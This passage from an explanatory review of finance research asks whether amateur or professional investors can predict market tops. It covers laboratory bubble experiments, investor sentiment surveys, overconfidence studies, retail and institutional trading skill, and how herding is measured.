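This does not show that the high earners foresaw the crash, because they became high earners by selling at high prices. A better test would be whether the same people sold early in a second market, but each person took part in only one.

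The scans provide some evidence that more than luck was involved. Around the time the high earners began to sell, activity rose in their right anterior insula, a part of the brain that responds to discomfort and financial risk. The low earners showed no similar rise. Among the 41 people with usable scans, those whose selling followed this activity more closely tended to earn more. The correlation was 0.46, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

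The review *How Neurobiology Elucidates the Role of Emotions in Financial Decision-Making* concludes that this activity could be used to predict who would sell in time. That goes further than the evidence, because the brain activity and the earnings came from the same markets, and nobody used the scans to identify the early sellers in advance.

Smith and colleagues also looked at the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward. When its activity was in the highest third of readings for a market, the price had an 11.7% chance of more than halving within five periods, compared with 2.6% when activity was in the lowest third. Excitement was therefore a warning sign, as supporters of contrarian indicators would expect, but about 88% of high readings were not followed by such a crash. The activity also rose and fell with the price, so it may have predicted crashes partly because the price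 was already high.

People whose buying followed this reward activity most closely earned the least. Trading was costly for most participants. Each extra trade was associated with earning about 14 cents less, and the average payout was about $21. Anyone could have earned their market's average payout by not trading at all.

Most participants were students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The study therefore mainly compares more and less successful amateurs and does not show whether professionals would have sold sooner.

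### From the laboratory to real markets

People in these experiments had far less to lose than someone investing their savings, though the payments were large enough to make most people pay attention. Weitzel and colleagues paid their main group of professionals an average of €76.50 for about 70 minutes, nearly twice their normal hourly pay after tax. The students received about a quarter as much.

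Unlike real investors, the traders in Weitzel and colleagues' experiment also knew that a share was worth 28 taler and that the market would end after 20 periods, or 40 minutes of trading, so they could be certain that any higher price would not last. If people misjudge the peak under these conditions, they are unlikely to do better when they must also guess what a share is worth and how many years a boom might last.

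The professionals' success at keeping prices sensible is less likely to carry over to real markets. They priced the shares well in the laboratory, but the researchers had told them what the dividends would be. Securitisation managers had no such information during the housing boom, and they misjudged the market even in decisions about their own homes.

Professionals in the laboratory also traded for themselves, so a participant who sold too early missed some gains but, unlike Julian Robertson in 1999, had no clients to lose. Laboratory results may therefore exaggerate how much professionals restrain prices in real markets.

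Students are an imperfect substitute for retail investors, many of whom are much older and have lived through at least one crash. None of these experiments put experienced retail investors in the same markets as professionals.

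## Surveys, sentiment measures and overconfidence

Unlike most laboratory markets, surveys reach experienced retail investors, and some have asked the same questions for decades.

### Expectations that follow prices

*Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns* (Greenwood and Shleifer, 2014) compared six surveys of what Americans expected from the stock market between 1963 and 2011. One survey, by Gallup, asked individual investors, often more than 700 a month, whether they were optimistic or pessimistic about the next 12 months. Another, by the firm Investors Intelligence, classified more than 120 investment newsletters as optimistic, pessimistic or neutral. A third asked the chief financial officers of large companies to forecast the market's return.

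Gallup's answers give a simple measure of mood:

balance = % optimistic − % pessimistic.

For a few years Gallup also asked respondents what percentage return they expected. *The Return of Survey Expectations* reports that their answers moved closely enough with the balance of optimists and pessimists to convert one measure into the other. An even split corresponds to an expected return of 8.5%.

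Sentiment was surprisingly similar across the groups. The correlation with Gallup's individuals was 0.77 for finance chiefs and 0.60 for newsletters. All three groups extrapolated from past returns. After share prices rose 20% in a year, Gallup's respondents expected a return about 1.8 percentage points higher over the next year than they otherwise would have. The latest quarter's return had about ten times as much influence on expectations as the quarterly return from a year earlier.

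High expectations tended to come before poor returns. When Gallup's respondents expected returns to be one percentage point higher, shares returned about 2 points less over the next year and 7.5 points less over the next three years, compared with a safe investment. The one-year result could be due to chance, and expectations explained less than 6% of the variation in returns. The three-year result looks much stronger, but Gallup's data cover only about 15 years, or five separate three-year periods, two of which included a severe crash.

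Optimism in newsletters, recorded since 1963, also preceded poor returns, and the link was stronger than chance would easily explain. The finance chiefs' optimism preceded poor returns too, but the link was too weak to rule out chance.

Expectations in Gallup's surveys were highest in January 2000, at 14.3%, two months before technology shares peaked, and lowest in February 2009, at 3.9%, a month before the market bottomed. But they never returned to the January 2000 level in the years studied, so an investor waiting for a repeat would have had no warning in October 2007, when the S&P 500 began a fall of more than half.

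Respondents seem to have meant what they said, since money flowed into share funds when expectations were high. More companies also listed their shares at those times, which suggests they supplied some of the shares that optimists wanted.

### Asset managers who expected less

Large asset managers did not get carried away in the same way. Dahlquist and Ibert (2024), in *Equity Return Expectations and Portfolios*, collected the forecasts that 22 of these firms had published or supplied on request. The firms managed more than $40 trillion in 2021, and most of the forecasts looked about ten years ahead. The researchers measured how much more the firms expected from shares than from government bonds:

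expected premium = expected yearly return on shares − yearly yield on bonds of the same length.

They compared this premium with the cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio, or CAPE, which divides share prices by companies' average inflation-adjusted earnings over the past ten years. When the CAPE was 10% higher, the firms expected a premium about 0.59 percentage points lower. Over the long run, actual premiums have fallen by almost exactly the same amount for each 10% increase in the CAPE. After allowing for the CAPE, the researchers found that the past year's return made no clear difference to the firms' forecasts.

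This is good judgement about value, but it doesn't help much in finding a top. In September 2020 BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, expected US shares to return 4.1% a year over the next five years, or about 22% in total, but the S&P 500 nearly doubled. The Economist's *How to spot a bubble* shows why such misses are common. In data from 1990 to 2024, a high CAPE at the start of a year was usually followed by poor returns over the next decade but had no relationship with returns over the next year.

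The firms also disagreed persistently. Differences between firms explained 78% of the variation in expected premiums, while the forecast date explained only about 4%. A firm that is always more pessimistic than its rivals will also be more pessimistic at a market top, so its pessimism then isn't evidence that it can predict tops.

The firms also did not act strongly on their forecasts. If the managers of a fund with 60% of its money in shares raise their expected premium from 4% to 5%, a standard model of investment predicts that they will raise the share holding to 75%. Dahlquist and Ibert's estimates imply an increase to less than 63%. One likely reason is that many funds have promised their clients a fixed mix of shares and bonds. Retail investors responded even less to their own expectations in an earlier study of Vanguard's clients.

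Few of the forecasts date from before 2010, so they can't show whether asset managers grew cautious before the tops of 2000 and 2007. The sample also leaves out firms that kept their forecasts private.

Part of the contrast with Greenwood and Shleifer comes from how the two studies measure expectations. When shares were expensive, finance chiefs expected a higher return on them over the next year, but a lower premium over bonds, because bond yields were higher too. For example, a finance chief might expect 7% from shares when bonds pay 5%, a premium of two points, and 5% from shares in a recession when bonds pay 1%, a premium of four points. The premium matters to someone choosing between shares and bonds, but the expected return is more useful for judging whether people foresaw a fall, since someone who expects shares to gain 7% is not predicting a crash.

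Institutions' expectations also differ from one another. Dahlquist and Ibert cite research by Andonov and Rauh, who found that public pension funds with better past returns expected better future returns. A later study, Dahlquist and Ibert's *Institutions’ Return Expectations Across Assets and Time*, found that several kinds of institution, including public pension funds, expected higher premiums in bad times than in good ones. Both findings can be true, because a pension fund with a good record may expect higher returns than other funds even if they all lower their expectations as prices rise.

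### Shiller's questionnaires

Robert Shiller has surveyed individual and institutional investors since the 1980s, asking both groups many of the same questions. He mailed his best-known questionnaire to 2,000 individuals and 1,000 institutional investors in the week of 19 October 1987, when US shares fell more than 20% in a day. Nearly 1,000 people replied.

Most respondents in both groups said they had thought the market was overpriced before the crash. Their answers are weak evidence that amateurs and professionals had both seen the danger, because Shiller asked them only after prices had collapsed, when it was easy to remember a passing doubt as a firm opinion. A person who had worried about high prices in August, bought more shares in September and lost money in October could honestly answer yes.

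Almost three in ten professionals and almost three in ten amateurs also said that, on the day of the crash, they had had a good idea of when prices would rebound. Many of them put this down to intuition or a gut feeling.

Shiller repeated his later surveys at regular intervals, which avoids the hindsight problem, but the answers are still hard to use for spotting tops. In the readings that Greenwood and Shleifer studied, an average of 82% of individuals expected the market to rise over the next year, and the proportion never fell below 67%, so anyone who followed the majority would have stayed in the market through every top.

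Many of the same people also think a sudden crash is quite likely. Goetzmann, Kim and Shiller used the surveys to study beliefs about one-day crashes like those of October 1929 and October 1987. Such crashes happened in only two of the 180 half-years from 1926 to 2015, or about 1%, but investors thought them far more likely than that. getAbstract's *Crash Beliefs from Investor Surveys* reports that the media seem to play a large part in this.

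### The shoeshine boy of 1929

The theory that amateur enthusiasm marks a market top usually comes with a story about Joseph Kennedy, the financier and father of President John F. Kennedy. Fortune's *When the Shoeshine Boys Talk Stocks* (1996) presents as fact that Kennedy got out of the market before the 1929 crash after a shoeshine boy gave him share tips. In Morningstar's *10 learnings from the Lone Wolf of Wall Street*, he started selling the same day and then made a fortune by betting that prices would fall.

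The story is poorly sourced. Nobody seems to have found an account of it from the time, and the earliest known version that names Kennedy is in a biography published in 1965, 36 years after the crash. Another financier, Bernard Baruch, had described a similar scene in his 1957 memoirs, with a shoeshine boy, taxi drivers, a beggar and Baruch's cook all following the market. Kennedy may have had the same experience, or writers may have attached Baruch's story to him.

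The 1965 version also has a different moral from the one people draw today. In it, Kennedy says the boy told him which shares would rise that day and was entirely correct. In a 1970 book, the boy also predicts the day's close with surprising accuracy. In both versions, Kennedy worries because a boy with no training knows as much as he does.

Even if the story were true, one well-timed sale would not show that the sign is reliable. In April 1996, Fortune asked what the shoeshine boys were talking about. The investor Howard Marks complained that same year that every cab driver wanted to discuss hot shares and funds, according to The Economist. The Nasdaq index then roughly quadrupled before it peaked in March 2000. The enthusiasm was real, but anyone who sold because of it would have missed most of the boom.

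### Testing enthusiasm as a signal

Kenneth Fisher and Meir Statman ran a more systematic test in *Investor Sentiment and Stock Returns* (2000). They compared the moods of individual investors, newsletter writers and Wall Street strategists, who advise clients on how much to hold in shares. In all three groups, greater optimism came before lower returns on the S&P 500. The relationship was statistically significant for individuals and strategists, but not for newsletter writers.

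This supports using amateur enthusiasm as a contrarian indicator, but it gives no reason to single out amateurs, because the professional strategists' optimism was a warning sign too. Fisher and Statman also found that the strategists' mood was almost unrelated to that of individuals, so the two groups were often wrong at different times. Watching both might work better than watching either one.

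A link between optimism and lower average returns is not enough to predict market tops. Suppose shares normally gain 0.8% a month, but only 0.4% after optimistic months. An investor who sold after every optimistic month would still earn less than one who stayed invested, unless cash paid at least 0.4% a month.

The American Association of Individual Investors recorded its highest ever proportion of optimists, 75%, in the first week of January 2000. Technology shares peaked nine weeks later, so the record optimism was a good signal of their top, but this is a single case.

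In December 2025 The Economist tried a newer measure of public excitement, Google searches for recent investment fads. These included bitcoin, Dogecoin, GameStop, cannabis shares and the technology fund ARKK. In every case the price fell considerably over the 12 months after searches peaked. For bitcoin, GameStop and ARKK, prices and searches peaked at almost the same time.

The Economist admitted that this was not a rigorous study, and it has two serious weaknesses. The magazine chose fads that people already knew had ended badly, leaving out popular investments that kept rising. And a peak in searches, like a peak in prices, is visible only afterwards. If weekly searches run 40, 60, 80, 70, 90, 50, an investor who sells after the first drop, from 80 to 70, has sold before the peak of 90. Waiting for a bigger drop avoids that mistake, but by then the price may have collapsed.

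The AI boom has been a hard test for this method. Searches for "AI stocks" peaked in mid-August 2025, but the shares kept rising for weeks. They wobbled that November, yet the S&P 500 was still setting records in October 2026, almost 14 months after the peak in searches. Searches for "AI bubble" peaked in early November 2025 and had mostly faded by January. Public worry was therefore no better a guide to the timing of a top than public excitement.

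The Economist also suggested, not entirely seriously, that investors watch for well-known sceptics going out of business. Julian Robertson announced that he was closing his fund in the month technology shares peaked, and Michael Burry told his investors in late October 2025 that he was closing his. If Burry's closure was a signal, it came almost a year before the record of October 2026.

The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, noted in *Bubble conditions in US equities and gold?* (2025) that retail investors had been putting a lot of money into both US shares and gold. But it added that researchers have no reliable evidence that falls after steep rises are predictable. This fits Greenwood, Shleifer and You's finding that steep rises make a crash much more likely but do not lower the average return.

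### Whose mood the measures track

Polls of individuals at least record amateurs' own opinions. Many other "sentiment" measures use market data, such as the number of companies going public and how much their shares rise on the first day. Analysts often assume that these measures capture small investors' excitement.

DeVault, Sias and Starks tested that assumption in *Sentiment Metrics and Investor Demand* (2019). Their method relies on the fact that every share sold has a buyer. When sentiment rises, volatile and speculative shares tend to gain compared with safe ones, so whoever is driving the change should be buying speculative shares. They found that institutions' ownership of these shares grew when sentiment rose, which means that individuals, as a group, were selling to them.

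DeVault and colleagues found that common professional habits, such as risk management and buying shares that have recently risen, explained a significant part of the pattern, so irrational excitement need not be the reason. Suppose a fund limits its expected loss on a bad day to $1 million. If shares that used to fall 4% on a bad day now fall only 2%, the fund can double its holding from $25 million to $50 million without breaking the limit. Many funds may do this at once in a calm, rising market. When prices start to swing again, they all have to sell to stay within their limits.

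This result weakens the shoeshine theory, because some of the best-known evidence for "amateur" enthusiasm reflects professional buying. It does not contradict Fisher and Statman's results for individuals, which came from surveying them directly.

Fund managers were also close to fully invested at the market tops of 2000 and 2007. Mutual funds that invest in shares held only about 4% of their assets in cash in March 2000 and about 3.5% in mid-2007, according to the Investment Company Institute, the US fund industry's trade body. These were very low levels for the time.

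Low cash is a less reliable contrarian indicator than those two dates suggest. Funds also held very little cash for much of the 2010s, while share prices kept rising, and again in autumn 2025, when managers surveyed by Bank of America held under 4%. Someone who sold whenever cash fell below 4% would have spent years out of a rising market. Managers may also keep cash low because their clients expect them to own shares, whatever the managers themselves think of prices.

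### Ranges that are too narrow

Overconfidence could help explain why so many people believe they can time the market when few can. Researchers often measure it by asking people for a range instead of a single forecast. They may ask for a low figure that the market's return has a 10% chance of falling below, and a high figure that it has a 10% chance of exceeding. A well-calibrated person's ranges will contain the actual return 80% of the time.

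Ben-David, Graham and Harvey applied this test to finance chiefs in *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), using more than 13,300 forecasts of the US stock market collected over ten years. The actual return fell within the 80% range only 36% of the time. The ranges were least accurate when markets were most uncertain, although the finance chiefs lowered the bottom of their ranges at those times.

Some arithmetic shows how large this error is. In Greenwood and Shleifer's data, the standard deviation of yearly returns, a measure of how widely they vary, was about 17 percentage points. If returns follow a bell curve, an 80% range has to extend about 1.28 standard deviations each way from the average:

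width = 2 × 1.28 × 17 ≈ 44 percentage points.

Someone who expects a return of 8% should therefore give a range from about −14% to 30%. A range that contains the outcome only 36% of the time would run from about 0% to 16%. The narrower range includes no losses, so someone who relies on it will be badly prepared for a crash.

Narrow ranges can also make people bet too much on a date. Suppose a trader is 80% sure that the market will peak within three months, and will gain $10,000 if right or lose $10,000 if wrong. The trader expects to make $6,000 on average. If such forecasts come true only 36% of the time, the bet loses $2,800 on average.

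Ben-David and colleagues studied corporate finance chiefs rather than professional traders, and they had no amateurs for comparison. The finance chiefs may also have been unlucky, because the ten years studied included the 2008 financial crisis. A single crash can make hundreds of people's forecasts wrong at once, so 13,300 forecasts provide much less evidence than 13,300 separate events would.

*Worse Than Chance?* (Törngren and Montgomery, 2004) compared professionals, including fund managers, analysts and brokers, with laypeople, who were psychology students. Participants saw pairs of well-known shares, with each company's name, industry and recent performance, and predicted which share would do better over the next month. They also rated how likely they were to be right.

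The professionals were more confident than the students but less accurate. They expected to be right about two-thirds of the time and were right about 40% of the time, while the students expected to be right just under 60% of the time and were right about half the time.

These results are too limited to show that professional knowledge makes forecasts worse. Only about 20 professionals took part, and they judged the same shares over the same short period. If most of them preferred large technology companies and those companies had a bad month, they would have done badly together. The evidence of overconfidence is more convincing, because choosing between two shares for one month is close to guessing, and the professionals did not recognise this.

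This evidence suggests that a professional's certainty about the market deserves little weight, and that an amateur who admits to guessing may have the more realistic view. It doesn't test whether either can predict market tops.

### Trading too much

Overconfidence seems to lead retail investors to trade too much. *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, by Brad Barber and Terrance Odean, examined the accounts of 66,465 households at a large US discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The fifth of households that traded most earned 11.4% a year after costs, compared with 16.4% for the average household and 17.9% for the market.

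Over six years, $10,000 grows to about $26,900 at 17.9% a year and to about $19,100 at 11.4%. Before costs, the most active households did about as well as the others, so the shares they chose were not unusually bad. They fell behind mainly because of commissions and the gap between buying and selling prices. Trading is much cheaper today, so the same habits might now cost less.

In *Boys Will Be Boys*, Barber and Odean tested the theory that overconfident investors trade more. Psychologists had found that men tend to be more overconfident than women about finance, so the theory predicts that men will trade more. Men traded 45% more than women. Trading lowered men's returns by 2.65 percentage points a year and women's by 1.72 points, compared with keeping the shares they already owned.

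This evidence is indirect because Barber and Odean did not measure anyone's confidence. Men may also trade more because they enjoy it or are more willing to take risks. Still, the results count against the idea that a typical amateur gains by trying to time the market. The period was a long boom, so most attempts to sell at the top were bound to be early.

### Paying for the chance to resell

José Scheinkman and Wei Xiong showed in *Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles*, published in 2003, how overconfidence could produce a bubble even if nobody extrapolates. Their model works roughly as follows:

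1. Two groups of investors follow the same news, but each group puts too much trust in a different source. They therefore often disagree about what a share is worth.
2. Nobody can sell short, so pessimists can only stay out of the market.
3. Whoever owns the share can sell it later if the other group becomes more optimistic.
4. Buyers will pay extra for that chance, so

price = the owner's own estimate of value + the value of being able to resell.

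Suppose both groups think today that a share is worth $100. In a year, each group will revise its estimate to either $120 or $80, with equal chances and independently of the other. An owner whose own estimate rises to $120 can keep the share. An owner whose estimate falls to $80 can sell for $120 if the other group has become optimistic. The owner ends up with only $80 if both groups are pessimistic, which happens a quarter of the time. Ignoring interest, the share is therefore worth

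¾ × $120 + ¼ × $80 = $110

to either group today. Everyone would pay $110 for a share that they all value at $100.

The more the groups are likely to disagree, the larger the bubble. If the estimates could move to $140 or $60 instead, the same calculation gives a price of $120. Disagreement also leads to more trading, because the share changes hands whenever the other group becomes more optimistic. That would explain why heavy trading and high prices often go together. The experiments by Weitzel and colleagues fit the model, since shares were more overpriced when traders' forecasts differed widely.

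Jianping Mei, Scheinkman and Xiong found further support in China, where some companies used to have A shares, which only Chinese investors could buy, and B shares, which carried the same rights but were reserved for foreigners. Between 1993 and 2000, A shares cost about five times as much on average and changed hands far more often. The price gap tended to be larger for companies whose A shares traded most. Other differences between the two groups of investors may also have widened the gap. For example, Chinese savers had few other investments to choose from.

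In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, some investors know that a share is overpriced and try to sell before the others. In Scheinkman and Xiong's model, each group believes that its own judgement is better and expects to sell to people who are making a mistake. Both models can explain why someone would pay more for a share than they think it is worth.

The model does not account for the extrapolation in the surveys. Greenwood and Shleifer point out that its investors disagree because of the information they trust, not because prices have recently gone up. The model also does not predict when the top will come, because the bubble shrinks when people disagree less or lose confidence in their own judgement, and neither change is easy to see coming.

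The overconfident investors in the model need not be amateurs. The calibration tests suggest that they could just as well be finance chiefs and fund managers, with each group of professionals paying extra for shares it expects to sell to another.

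## Trading skill outside bubbles, and herding

Market tops are rare, so researchers see only a few attempts to predict each one. They can study millions of decisions in ordinary trading, and if a group can forecast prices, its trades should show some sign of it. However, most of this evidence is about choosing between shares, and the accounts in Shanghai showed that investors can be good at that without knowing when a boom will end.

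### Amateurs' losses in Taiwan

The most complete evidence against amateurs comes from *Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2009), which used the trading records of every investor in Taiwan's stock market. Between 1995 and 1999, trading lowered individuals' combined return by 3.8 percentage points a year, while institutions raised their returns by 1.5 points a year. Individuals' losses equalled 2.2% of Taiwan's gross domestic product.

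About two-thirds of the individuals' losses came from commissions and transaction taxes, which have nothing to do with forecasting. Another 27% came from choosing the wrong shares, and only 7%, or less than 0.3 points a year, from moving money in and out of the market at the wrong times. Amateurs' timing of the Taiwanese market was therefore slightly poor, but trading too often hurt them far more, as it did American households in the 1990s.

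Almost all the losses from bad trades came from aggressive orders, in which the trader accepts the best available price to trade immediately. With a passive order, the trader sets a price and waits for someone to accept it. If sellers are asking $101 for a share and buyers are offering $99, an aggressive buyer pays $101, while a passive buyer may get the share for $99 or may miss it.

### Retail orders that predicted returns

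American data from a few years later look much better for amateurs. Kelley and Tetlock (2011), in *How Wise Are Crowds?*, studied 225 million retail orders from dozens of brokers between 2003 and 2007, about a third of all trading by Americans who managed their own investments. For each share and each day they calculated

imbalance = (shares bought − shares sold) ÷ (shares bought + shares sold).

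If amateurs bought 600 shares of a company and sold 400, the imbalance was 0.2.

Shares with a high imbalance later outperformed those with a low one. Kelley and Tetlock estimate that buying the tenth of shares amateurs favoured most and selling short the tenth they favoured least would have earned 7% to 8% a year before trading costs. Prices did not fall back over the following year, as they probably would have if amateurs' buying had simply pushed them up.

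Aggressive orders also predicted company news. In the week after amateurs bought a share most heavily, the odds that the company's earnings would beat analysts' forecasts were about 25% higher than after they sold it most heavily. Some amateurs evidently knew something useful, perhaps from working in an industry or noticing what customers bought. Passive orders predicted returns but not news. People who placed them tended to buy after a fall and gain when the price recovered, which requires no special knowledge of the company.

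Amateurs' buying predicted returns at least twice as well as their selling did. Kelley and Tetlock suggest this is because anyone can buy any share, while most people can sell only what they own. Someone who hears bad news about a company usually has no shares in it to sell. People also sell to pay for things. The result weakens the case that amateurs foresee tops, because calling a top means deciding to sell.

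### Amateurs who bet on a fall

Short sales are a better test of pessimism than ordinary sales, because people may sell shares they own just to raise cash. Kelley and Tetlock (2017), in *Retail Short Selling and Stock Prices*, examined nearly 7 million short sales from the same brokers. After adjusting for risk, the shares that amateurs shorted most returned about 9% a year less than those they did not short. Institutions' short sales did not account for most of the effect, so amateurs were not just copying professionals.

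The retail short sellers did best in small companies and in shares that other retail investors had recently bought most heavily. Kelley and Tetlock think these traders knew the retail crowd well enough to recognise when it was too enthusiastic. This supports a version of the contrarian theory in which some amateurs profit from the excitement of others. However, the evidence covers individual shares over weeks and months, and does not show that anyone could use the crowd's mood to time the whole market.

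Amateurs who sell short are also unusual. In an earlier sample from one broker, only 13% of investors ever sold short. Those who did traded four times as often as the rest and owned more than twice as much in shares.

Websites can collect pessimistic opinions from people who would never sell short. CAPS, a site run by the investment company Motley Fool, invited members to predict whether a share would do better or worse than the market. It paid them nothing but published their records and ranked them. *The “CAPS” Prediction System and Stock Market Returns* (Avery, Chevalier and Zeckhauser, 2015) analysed about 5 million picks made by more than 60,000 people between November 2006 and December 2011.

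The table shows average returns over the three months after each pick. The last column gives the return on companies of similar size over the same periods.

| Year of pick | Share of picks that were positive | Return after positive picks | Return after negative picks | Return on similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 81.8% | −0.9% | −6.0% | −2.0% |
| 2008 | 81.2% | −11.4% | −13.1% | −9.6% |
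| 2009 | 81.6% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 13.8% |
| 2010 | 84.9% | 4.8% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 2011 | 82.8% | −1.4% | −1.3% | 0.6% |

Negative picks were informative overall, while positive ones did about as well as the market. The advantage was largest in 2007 and 2008, but in 2009 shares that members had marked down beat similar companies. This pattern may partly reflect members' dislike of risky shares, which tend to fall further in a crash and rise further in a recovery. Risk cannot fully explain the results, because after adjusting for several common kinds of it, Avery and colleagues found that the fifth of shares with the highest proportion of positive picks beat the fifth with the lowest by 12.8% a year.

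Avery and colleagues suggest that negative opinions carried more information because acting on bad news is difficult and expensive. If few people can bet against a share, bad news takes longer to affect its price, so someone who posts a negative opinion on a website can be ahead of the market. These limits to arbitrage also let bubbles grow.

The CAPS members gave no warning of the 2008 crash. The proportion of positive picks barely moved between 2007 and 2008, while US shares were falling by more than half from their October 2007 peak. It would be unfair to call this a failed forecast, because the site asked only which shares would beat the market. A member could expect every share to fall and still pick most of them to beat the market.

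Members also made the most picks in early 2008, shortly before the worst of the crash. An investor who bought similar companies whenever members made picks would have earned an average of 0.16% over the next three months. Spreading the same purchases evenly over the five years would have earned 1.38%. The gap reflects when people joined more than what they predicted, because the site was growing in the years before the crash.

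### How good predictions can lose money

Amateurs' trades can predict returns and still lose money. In *Resolving a Paradox*, Barber, Lin and Odean (2023) argue that both can be true because studies such as Kelley and Tetlock's count every share equally, while amateurs put much more money into some shares than others. They spend heavily on a few widely discussed companies, whose shares tend to do badly afterwards.

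Suppose amateurs buy $100 of a quiet share, which rises 4%, and $900 of a much-discussed one, which falls 2%. Then

average return, counting both shares equally = (4% − 2%) ÷ 2 = 1%

return on the money invested = ($4 − $18) ÷ $1,000 = −1.4%.

A researcher who counts shares equally will conclude that amateurs pick well. The amateurs themselves have lost $14.

Barber, Lin and Odean tested a strategy of buying the fifth of shares with the most retail net buying and selling short the fifth with the most net selling. It lost 14.8% a year among shares with unusually heavy retail trading and gained 6.6% a year among all the others. Figures in their *Internet Appendix for “Resolving a Paradox”* show that about a tenth of the shares amateurs were buying most on a typical day had unusually heavy retail trading, and that this tenth attracted nearly 30% of the money.

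People who made smaller trades concentrated even more on attention-grabbing shares and did worse, so an amateur with little money may have a poorer record than the retail average suggests. Data from China are consistent with this. *Understanding Retail Investors* sorts Chinese investors by account size and argues that earlier studies seemed to conflict partly because they covered different kinds of amateurs.

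The same arithmetic applies to professionals who follow retail trading. Klement, in *No, retail traders aren’t the smart money*, points out that a hedge fund can't copy amateurs' purchases in thousands of companies, so it will naturally copy the most popular purchases, which are the ones that lose money.

Results weighted by money seem more relevant to predicting tops than results that count every company equally. Amateurs' wise investments in a thousand small companies have little effect on a boom if most of their money goes into a few famous ones.

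### Trades with the wrong label

Some of the conflict between studies may come from errors in the data. Public records of US trades do not show who placed an order, so many researchers identify amateurs' trades by looking for prices that include a fraction of a cent, a method developed by Boehmer and colleagues. The firms that fill amateurs' orders often improve the price by less than a cent, while trades on exchanges usually take place at whole cents.

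In *A (Sub)penny for Your Thoughts* (2024), Barber, Huang and colleagues tested this method by placing about 85,000 retail trades themselves. The method identified only 35% of them as retail, and it mislabelled 28% of those, marking purchases as sales or sales as purchases. If amateurs made 60 purchases and 40 sales of a share, and 28% of each were mislabelled, a researcher would count about 54 purchases and 46 sales. The imbalance would shrink from 0.20 to less than 0.09, making real differences between shares harder to see.

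*Revisiting Boehmer et al. (2021)* (2024) finds that the link between retail buying and later returns depends on the period and on how researchers identify retail trades. Kelley and Tetlock avoided the identification problem because their data included a code for each retail order, but their results cover only five years, most of them good for shares.

Boehmer and colleagues also tested market timing directly, using trades from 2010 to 2015. They found that retail investors had some skill at picking shares, but their total net buying did not predict the direction of the overall market. Errors in labelling the trades could have hidden a weak relationship. The period also included no crash on the scale of 2000 or 2008 for investors to predict.

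### Professionals buy better than they sell

Mutual fund managers also seem to have some skill in choosing shares, though their clients rarely benefit. In a 2000 study, Russ Wermers found that the shares owned by US mutual funds beat the market by 1.3% a year, while the funds' investors earned 1% a year less than the market. Fees and trading costs explained 1.6 percentage points of the difference. The rest came mostly from the funds' holdings of cash and bonds, which earned less than shares. A sizable minority of managers appear to beat the market even after costs, but clients have to identify them in advance to benefit.

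*Selling Fast and Buying Slow* (Akepanidtaworn, Di Mascio and colleagues, 2021) analyzed managers' purchases and sales separately. It used daily records of 783 portfolios from 2000 to 2016, covering 2.4 million purchases and 2 million sales. The portfolios were worth $573 million each on average, and most belonged to large clients, such as pension funds, that had hired a manager to beat the market.

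The researchers compared each sale with selling the same dollar amount of another holding, picked at random from those the manager did not trade that day. Suppose a manager sells $1 million of shares in a brewery. If those shares rise 9% over the next year and the random holding rises 8%, selling the brewery shares instead of the other holding cost the client $10,000.

The managers' purchases did more than one percentage point a year better than buying more of a random existing holding, but their sales did about 0.8 points a year worse than selling a random holding.

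The managers appear to have given little thought to selling. In interviews, one described it as "simply a cash raising exercise for the next buying idea". They were over 50% more likely to sell their best and worst recent performers than shares with middling returns, which suggests extreme returns drew their attention. Akepanidtaworn and colleagues found no similar habit in the managers' purchases. When the same manager relied more on this shortcut, the cost rose to almost 1.8 points a year.

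Managers' sales of a share did better than random sales on days when the company announced its earnings. The announcement gave them a reason to look closely at the share, so they could evidently sell well when they paid attention. Their sales were worse when the whole portfolio had been losing money, so their judgement may be at its poorest just after a top.

This evidence is about selling, but it does not directly test market timing, because a manager who sells one share to buy another is still in the market. The study found that managers were bad at choosing which shares to sell, but it cannot show whether they would have been equally bad at deciding when to hold cash. Many did not have that choice, because their clients had hired them to own shares.

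The Taiwanese institutions did better, profiting from both their aggressive and their passive trades. They traded in a market full of amateurs who lost money to them. American fund managers compete mainly with each other, so the same skill may earn them less.

### Buying in the crash of 2020

The start of the Covid-19 pandemic briefly reversed the usual roles. The S&P 500 fell 34% between 19 February and 23 March 2020, then set a new record in August. In *Do Institutional Investors Stabilize Equity Markets in Crisis Periods?*, Glossner, Matos and colleagues found that shares with more institutional owners fell further, and concluded that institutions had made the crash worse.

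Ivo Welch reports in *The Wisdom of the Robinhood Crowd* that customers of Robinhood, whose phone app is popular with young and inexperienced investors, added to their holdings as prices fell and profited from the recovery. He combined their holdings into a single portfolio, which had good timing and good returns for its level of risk between mid-2018 and mid-2020.

Amateurs could profit here without forecasting anything, because institutions that needed cash quickly had to accept low prices. Suppose a fund's clients withdraw their money in a panic, and the fund has to sell shares worth $100 for $94. An amateur who buys them makes 6.4% when the price returns to $100. The gain compensates the amateur for supplying cash when few others would. Kelley and Tetlock explain the profits on amateurs' passive orders similarly.

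Ozik, Sadka and Shen support this account in *Flattening the Illiquidity Curve* (2021). They estimate that retail trading reduced the pandemic's effect on the cost and difficulty of trading shares by roughly 40%. It helped less in shares with heavy media coverage, where amateurs may have been joining the rush to trade instead of taking the other side of those trades.

As with the retail buying of April 2025, we can learn little from this about predicting tops. Robinhood's customers kept buying throughout, rather than selling in February and buying back in March. Welch's data also end in mid-2020, soon after the rebound, which makes anyone who bought during the fall look more skilled. And he could see only how many customers owned each share, not how much money they had in it.

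### How to measure a herd

Both theories about amateurs depend on how much amateurs act together. If their decisions were unrelated, their mistakes would mostly cancel out and their enthusiasm could not signal a market top.

Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny proposed the standard measure of herding in 1992:

herding = difference between the share of traders buying and the normal share − difference expected by chance.

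The first difference is always taken as positive, so a rush to sell counts as herding too. Suppose 60 of the 100 investors who trade a company's shares in a given quarter are buyers, and 50% is normal. The difference is 0.10. But if 100 people each decided by tossing a coin, the number of buyers would differ from 50 by about four on average. Subtracting 0.04 for chance gives a herding score of 0.06.

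The adjustment for chance matters most when few people trade. If 6 of 10 investors are buyers, the difference is again 0.10, but coin tosses would produce an average difference of 0.12. The score is then −0.02, which is no sign of herding.

The "normal" share of buyers is the average across all companies in the same period. The measure is therefore good at detecting a rush into one stock but poor at detecting a rush into the whole market, which is the kind of herding that matters near a market top. If 70% of the traders in every company's stock are buyers during a boom, 70% becomes normal and the measure shows no herding.

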